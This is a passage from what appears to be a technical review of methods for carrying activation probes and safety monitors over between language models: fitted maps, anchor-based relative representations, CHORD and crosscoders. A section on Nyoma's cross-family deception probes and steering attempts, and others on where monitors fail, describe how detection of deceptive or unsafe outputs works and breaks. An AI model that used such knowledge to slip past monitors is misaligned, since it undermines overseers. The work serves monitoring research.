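| A translated one from a different question | 0.5% |
| A random vector of the usual length | 0% |

Adding a small translated vector made no reliable difference, since the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points. Replacing the activation ruined the answers, even after Zhang and Xin corrected the replacement's length.

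A cosine of 0.97 between a translated activation and the real one corresponds to an angle of about 13°. At the usual length of 69, the translated activation would miss the real one by about 16. If that error pointed in a random direction, its component along any given probe in Pythia-410M would be only about 0.5, because the model has a width of 1,024. The error might therefore hardly affect a probe, but the later layers receive all of it.

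The failed replacement is therefore good evidence that a close match does not guarantee a usable activation. The lack of improvement from the small vectors is weaker evidence, because even a perfect map might have made no difference. The larger model had already processed the full question, and the smaller one probably had little useful information to add. Even when the larger model received the smaller model's information as text, it answered only 8.3% of the questions correctly.

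Chen and colleagues also replaced whole activations in a Pythia model, and the loss rose from 3.14 to 3.99, so performance got clearly worse but did not collapse. Their test averaged over all the words in ordinary web text, many of which are easy to predict, while Zhang and Xin required an answer that the model rarely got right even before the replacement. Chen and colleagues also fitted their maps to activations at their original lengths.

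### Deception probes on three model families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a deception probe trained on one model family works on others. It uses 48 neutral anchor prompts, the same for every model, instead of fitting a map as the studies above do. It describes each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations of those prompts, puts each model's similarities on a common scale, and passes them to a linear probe.

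Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B about 24 facts, once directly and once with an instruction to play a fictional role in which the fact was false. Probes moved between the models had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the target model lied to win a bluffing game rather than to play a role.

The prompts with instructions to lie were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting length. To check this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and the AUROC of the probe moved from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

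Nyoma found that the filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so the control may have introduced a new difference as well as removing an old one. The Phi-3 result is unresolved, which leaves one pair of models for which the transfer does not depend on length.

Even for that pair, the probe may detect the instruction to play a role or bluff rather than the lie itself. Kumar's probes detected instructions to lie even when the model answered truthfully, and matching prompt lengths does not rule this out. Such instructions are probably easier to detect in any model than a lie the model was not instructed to tell.

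Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen with its own deception direction. Adding the direction to honest answers produced no plausible lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from lies never restored the correct answer. All eight attempts to produce lies passed a looser criterion, which counted any answer without the correct word, but the answers were incoherent. The experiment used no map between models, so even within one model a direction can be good for detection but useless for steering.

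### Why the results differ

Detecting something in a translated activation has generally been easier than making a model use it. Translation errors affect a probe only if they lie along its own direction. A steering vector changes the input to all later layers but leaves the original activation in place. Replacing the activation removes everything the map failed to translate, so it is the hardest test, and it had the worst results. The failures of injected activations are therefore not strong evidence against using a map to move a detector.

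This doesn't explain why probes transferred well between families for Sadeghi and Becker but poorly in the informal study. The difference can't be due only to the concept, because both studies tested sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept at least 86% of their AUROC above chance, while the informal study's probe had an accuracy of about 50%. But the reviews differed, and single sentences about films may be harder than longer reviews of shops and restaurants.

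Model size could matter, because larger models may represent sentiment more consistently. Sadeghi and Becker's models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, while the pair in the informal study had about 2 billion. But Nyoma's Qwen and SmolLM2 models were just as small, and their probes transferred well. So small size alone doesn't prevent transfer, at least for a property as easy to detect as an instruction to lie.

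The maps differed as well. Many of the informal study's maps could carry at most 256 independent directions, and a probe that uses a direction outside these would fail. Raising this limit from 32 to 128 brought the sport probe close to its full accuracy within the Llama family, but helped little between Gemma and Qwen. The informal study also chose the layers with the highest CKA, which may not be the layers where a sentiment probe works best. Fitting Sadeghi and Becker's maps to the informal study's Gemma and Qwen models, and measuring AUROC, would show whether the models or the method caused the weak result.

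## Replacing coordinates with relations to shared examples

A fitted map works for one pair of models, so a developer who changes models again needs a new map. The alternative is to describe each input in a way that doesn't depend on a model's coordinates. Moschella and colleagues proposed the relative representation, which lists how similar an input is to each of a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors.

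### Why angles survive a rotation

If the anchors have the activations a₁ to a_k, the relative representation of an activation h is

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, a_k)), where cos(h, a) = h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖)

The list has k entries regardless of the model's width, so a probe trained on such lists can run on any model that has processed the anchors.

Suppose a second model's activations are a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the first model's, so h becomes c·hQ and a becomes c·aQ, with QQᵀ = I and c > 0. Their dot product becomes c²·hQQᵀaᵀ = c²(h·a), and their lengths become c‖h‖ and c‖a‖. The factor c² cancels in the cosine, so every entry of r(h) stays the same, and computing r(h) doesn't require knowing Q or c.

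The earlier two-coordinate example shows how this helps a probe. A 90° rotation ruined the probe (1, 0), which had separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. The example now also includes two anchors, A and B, and a second probe that subtracts an activation's cosine with B from its cosine with A.

| | Original model | Rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of unsafe prompts | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Mean of safe prompts | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
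| Anchors A and B | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| Cosines of the unsafe mean with A and B | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Cosines of the safe mean with A and B | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Ordinary probe's scores (unsafe, safe) | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Anchored probe's scores (unsafe, safe) | 1.41 and −1.41 | 1.41 and −1.41 |

A general linear map changes the angles between activations. The activation (1, 2) has cosines of 0.45 and 0.89 with the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a second model stretches the first axis by a factor of 3, the activation becomes (3, 2), the anchors become (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosines become 0.83 and 0.55. The activation is now closer in angle to the first anchor than to the second, so a probe that subtracts the second cosine from the first gives a positive score instead of a negative one. A fitted linear map could undo this stretch,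 but replacing coordinates with cosines to the anchors does not.

Adding the same vector to every activation also changes the angles between them. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the normalization in many networks to keep activations centred. Relative representations therefore require the two models' activations to have similar geometry, not just to contain the same information.

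### What an anchored probe computes

A linear probe on cosines, with one weight wⱼ per anchor, computes

Σ wⱼ cos(h, aⱼ) + b = (h/‖h‖)·(Σ wⱼ aⱼ/‖aⱼ‖) + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the activation scaled to length 1. Its direction is a weighted sum of the anchors' directions. When the probe moves to another model, the weights stay the same but the anchors' activations change, so the sum gives a new direction. In the table, the anchors have equal lengths, so this direction is proportional to A − B. A − B is (2, 0) in the original model and (0, 2) in the rotated one, which is the correct direction in both.

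An anchored probe is a set of instructions for building a probe from the target model's activations. Like a fitted map, it requires texts that both models have processed, but it doesn't require fitting a map between their activations.

### Moving anchored probes between language models

Bakker and Louizos adapted the method to monitoring language models:

1. Choose 300 texts from the training data as anchors, or 600 for the safety tasks. Run them through the source model and join the activations of all layers, at the last token, into one long vector. For Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
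2. Build the same kind of vector for each monitored text and compute its angle to every anchor, which is the arccosine of the cosine.
3. Train a logistic regression on these angles, using labels for the source model.
4. Run the anchors through the target model and apply the probe there with the same weights. This step needs no labels from the target.

Joining the layers removes the need to match layers between models. It also preserves the invariance, because the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products from each layer. Using angles instead of cosines barely changes what the probe computes, since the arccosine is nearly a straight line except close to 0° and 180°.

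They tested three kinds of task. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question, and the probe predicts the correct option from the activations just before the answer. In the second, the probe predicts whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, would label the model's response unsafe. In the third, the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution whether the final answer will be correct. The first two tasks used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The third used four models from different families.

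The table gives average AUROCs. "Moved" averages over all pairs of different models, and the share is the fraction of the anchored probe's AUROC above 0.5 that remains after the move. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that did best on the other source models, again without using labels from the target model.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe, moved | Share kept | Moved, with a chosen source |
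|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% | 0.962 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | almost 100% | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% | 0.731 |
| BeaverTails (unsafe responses) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 69% | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat (unsafe responses) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 84% | 0.836 |
| MATH (correct solutions) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 79% | 0.780 |

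The headline claim that transfer preserves at least 85% of the AUROC above chance refers to the last column, averaged within each kind of task. It does not hold for every dataset or for a randomly chosen source model.

A control with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, shows that the anchors matter. Ordinary probes moved between the two models averaged 0.480 on the multiple-choice tasks, while anchored probes averaged 0.940. The ordinary probes' scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.695 across tasks and directions, so a high score on a single transfer could have misleadingly suggested that the models shared coordinates.

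Recall fell further than AUROC. At a 10% false-positive rate, anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails responses on the model they were trained on, but only 55% when transferred to another model. On Toxic-chat, recall fell from 66% to 48%. The BeaverTails figures are noisy because each test set had 200 prompts and only about 2% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses were unsafe, which leaves around four positive examples for that model.

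### The model's own state or a property of the question

On the multiple-choice questions, Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict which option the model was about to choose. With a chosen source, these probes kept 99.1% of their AUROC above chance when transferred, compared with 90.7% for probes that predicted the correct option. The probes that transferred best therefore detected something about the model's own state, but only the letter it was about to write. A monitor gains little from this because the letter appears in the output anyway.

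The probes for the correct option may depend largely on which option the model chooses. The six models chose the correct option on 95.8% of SciQ questions, 87.4% of MMLU questions and 68.8% of TruthfulQA questions. Because the correct option is A about as often as B, a probe that detected only the model's choice would have AUROCs of about 0.96, 0.87 and 0.69. The moved probes ranked the datasets in the same order but scored somewhat higher, at 0.992, 0.959 and 0.725. A probe that also detected how strongly the model favours its choice would probably score higher.

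Other results fit this explanation. Across 36 combinations of target model and dataset, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the average AUROC of the probes moved to it. In a test on MMLU, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A probe that detects the model's preferred answer would improve because the larger model more often prefers the correct one. Moving a probe from the larger model to the smaller one gave an AUROC of only 0.505.

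These averages do not prove the explanation. A direct test would score the moved probes only on questions the target model gets wrong, where a probe that follows the model's choice should do worse than chance. On TruthfulQA, the probes trained on each model score 0.891, while the models are right 68.8% of the time. Those probes clearly detect more than the model's choice, but much of that extra information did not transfer.

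The other tasks don't isolate the model's state either. Whether a response is unsafe depends mostly on its text, which a fixed reader model could also classify. Whether a solution will be correct depends on both the model and the problem, but hard problems tend to be hard for every model, so a probe could do fairly well by recognizing difficulty. None of these tasks requires a probe to detect something that a model represents but does not express, such as that its answer is false. Nyoma's anchored deception probes came closer, but they may have detected the instruction to deceive.

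### Failures when the target still represents the property

Some probes failed when moved to a target model, even though a probe trained on that model worked. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B's own anchored probe did well, but probes moved to it from the other five models averaged 0.464. Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest accuracy of the six models, at 55.8%. The failures on this model account for only part of the loss on TruthfulQA, because the average over the other five targets is only about 0.78.

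On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429. The weights learned on Mistral must have depended more on relations that the two models do not share, because any disagreement between the models' geometries is the same in both directions and cannot fully explain the gap.

Moved probes failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, which was not used to train or choose the probes. They scored 0.524 at detecting correct mathematical solutions, while an anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.787. Moved probes averaged 0.944 on multiple-choice questions with the same model, so its geometry is not unusual in general. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the cause may be its design, which sends each token through only some of its specialized subnetworks. GPT-OSS also generates reasoning before its answer, so its first 128 tokens may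 be a different kind of text from the other models' solutions.

Results for two other new models, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B, also depended on the task. Moved probes for the correct option averaged 0.902 on OLMo and 0.936 on Gemma, while those for Toxic-chat scored 0.876 and 0.726.

Similar geometry between models is a poor predictor of which transfers will fail. Bakker and Louizos measured how well pairs of models agree on the distances between anchors and found a rank correlation of only 0.146 between this agreement and the AUROC of the transferred safety probes. The target's accuracy is a much better predictor, but measuring it requires labels.

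### New data and updated models

Anchored probes can also tolerate some changes in the data. Bakker and Louizos applied probes trained on MATH to GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems. On the same model, ordinary probes scored 0.630 and anchored ones 0.753. Anchored probes applied to both a new model and a new dataset still scored 0.705. Safety probes did less well when both changed, scoring 0.651 when trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat, and 0.796 in the other direction.

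Fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on refusals with LoRA lowered the AUROC of ordinary XSTest probes by 0.051 to 0.097. Anchored probes that joined six layers lost only 0.003 to 0.036, but the anchors may not be the reason, because each ordinary probe used a single layer. Single-layer anchored probes lost less than ordinary probes on the 3B model but more on the 7B model, where one update lowered their AUROC by 0.130. An ordinary probe on the six joined layers would be a fairer comparison.

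### The price of using anchors

Varying the number of anchors from 100 to 400 hardly changed the results on multiple-choice questions, except on TruthfulQA, where fewer anchors did slightly better. The content of the anchors matters more than their number. Moschella and colleagues recommend taking anchors from every class that a classifier has to distinguish.

When probes trained on BeaverTails were applied to Toxic-chat, the new prompts lay further from their nearest anchors than when probes trained on Toxic-chat were applied to BeaverTails. Bakker and Louizos tried mixing unlabelled anchors from both datasets, in a variant that averaged each anchor over the model's response. At a 10% false-positive rate, recall on Toxic-chat rose from 25% to 36%, but the average AUROC over both directions fell from 0.750 to 0.704.

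The anchors also have to be in the same order in both models, though some errors are tolerable. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and matched the two sets using only the distances between anchors. This recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes scored 0.790 with the recovered order, 0.832 with the correct order and 0.548 with a random one. Confusing an anchor with a similar one probably does little harm. The method recovered far fewer matches between model families, only 5.3% on Toxic-chat.

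Angles discard an activation's length and, if there are fewer anchors than dimensions, any part of it at right angles to all the anchors. This lowered the probes' AUROC by at most 0.016 in the table above when they were tested on the model they were trained on. The typical size of the angles can also differ between models. Small neural networks trained on the angles averaged an AUROC of only 0.577 on BeaverTails when moved to another model. Rescaling the target model's angles using its own anchors raised the average to 0.765, but made little difference for linear probes.

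With 600 anchors and 131,072 numbers per vector, computing the angles takes about 79 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary probe. Computing the angles is still only about 1% of the computation that an 8-billion-parameter model does for each token. A probe on cosines instead of angles could avoid most of these multiplications, because the weighted sum of anchors has to be computed only once.

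### Relations within a single answer

CHORD, the detector of wrong answers that Deng and colleagues developed, uses no anchors. It looks at relations among the parts of one answer. In the simplest version, the relation between tokens t and u at one layer is

R(t, u) = exp(−|t − u|/τ) · ‖h_t − h_u‖

R is large for tokens that are close together in the text but have very different activations, and τ sets how fast it decreases with distance. The team replaced each token's activation with an average of the other tokens' activations, weighted by R, and then averaged the results over the answer. Other versions use relations between layers or between blocks of neighbouring coordinates, or combine these with the relations between tokens.

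The table compares these summaries with raw activations on the five pairs of models from the padding test. The AUROC is for a small neural network trained on one model in each pair and tested on the other.

| Input | Neighbour overlap | AUROC on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.03–0.11 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.10–0.24 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.17–0.30 | 0.62–0.67 |
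| Relations between blocks of coordinates | 0.07–0.21 | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.15–0.30 | 0.69–0.73 |

Perplexity scored about 0.63 in the same test, and semantic entropy about 0.75. The simple relations therefore transfer, but not well enough to replace existing methods.

It is unclear why these detectors transfer at all. The weights R between tokens depend only on distances, so a rotation leaves them unchanged. But the weighted average is a vector in the model's native coordinates, so a rotation changes it just as it changes a raw activation. The network may have learned to use the vector's length, which rotation does not change. Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to shared relations, but testing the detectors on a randomly rotated copy of the source model would show how much of the improvement depends on coordinates.

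#### The full detector

The full version of CHORD learns its relations instead of using a fixed formula:

1. Divide the activations from selected layers and tokens into blocks of coordinates, after padding all models to the same width. Each combination of layer, token and block becomes a node in a graph.
2. Multiply each block by a learned matrix and add learned vectors that encode its layer, token and position.
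3. Describe every pair of nodes by how far apart they are in layer, token and block, and by the cosine and distance between their vectors.
4. Use an attention mechanism to pass information between nodes, taking these descriptions into account. Then combine all nodes into one vector and estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

Training uses a form of meta-learning that repeatedly holds out one source model to stand in for a new one. The detector learns from the other source models, and training favours changes that also improve its performance on the held-out model.

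Deng and colleagues tested CHORD on a model family left out of training, the same test used for the four detectors that had failed to transfer.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 |
| CHORD without meta-learning | 0.727 |
| InterrogateLLM, the best method without training | 0.715 |
| CHORD without the relation-aware attention | 0.708 |
| Four ordinary trained detectors | 0.498–0.518 |

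CHORD had the highest score in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead was smallest on programming problems, where it scored 0.734 and InterrogateLLM scored 0.694. InterrogateLLM checks whether a model can reconstruct the question from the answer. Without either meta-learning or the attention mechanism, CHORD was about as good as InterrogateLLM, so relations alone do not account for the result.

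CHORD still multiplies blocks of native coordinates by fixed weights, so the symmetry argument applies to part of its input. The cosines and distances between nodes may carry over better than the coordinates, because even an arbitrary projection roughly preserves distances if it keeps enough dimensions. Like the mathematics probes, CHORD might also recognize questions that most models get wrong.

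Deng and colleagues separately tested CHORD on the same model with a benchmark left out of training, and it averaged 0.780. Unlike Bakker and Louizos, they did not test a new model and a new benchmark together.

### Axes defined by behaviour

Describing an activation by its effect on the model's output also avoids native coordinates. Perplexity is a very simple description of this kind. Murphy and Brostow's word vectors give a more detailed one, because the dot product h·vₜ measures roughly how much an activation promotes word t. A list of these products for a few thousand words would mean the same thing in every model that shares the words.

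Such a list would also survive changes that alter angles. Suppose a model's activations change from h to hA, where A is any invertible matrix, and the later layers compensate so that the outputs stay the same. A small change δ in the activation becomes δA, but its effect on word t's score must remain δ·vₜ. The new word vector must therefore be A⁻¹vₜ, written as a column, and

(hA)(A⁻¹vₜ) = h·vₜ

Stretching an axis changes the angles to anchors but leaves this product the same.

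The drawback is that a detector using this list could miss a property that no single word captures.

### Features learned jointly for several models

Researchers can also learn shared axes from data. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several models, or several layers, at once. For two models A and B that process the same text, it learns one list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … and a separate direction for each feature in each model:

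h_A ≈ f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …  and  h_B ≈ f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

The directions d₁ᴬ and d₁ᴮ can differ completely, even in length, but f₁ is the same number for both models. A probe trained on the feature strengths therefore does not depend on either model's coordinates. Unlike angles to anchors, feature strengths can also stay the same when the two models stretch their axes by different amounts.

In the standard design, the encoder computes feature strengths from both models' activations, so a detector would have to run both models. Universal sparse autoencoders avoid this by giving each model its own encoder, trained to produce features from which all the models' activations can be reconstructed. A developer could then train a probe on features computed from model A and apply it to features computed from model B. Each new model still needs its own trained encoder, just as it needs its own adapter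 in ACT-ViT, but training the encoder doesn't require labels.

Features learned through joint training may not be shared by both models. A crosscoder can give a feature a long decoder vector in one model and a near-zero one in the other, and a probe that relies on that feature would have almost nothing to detect in the second model. As with a fitted map, the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the whole activation, so the crosscoder may fail to capture a weak signal that a detector needs.
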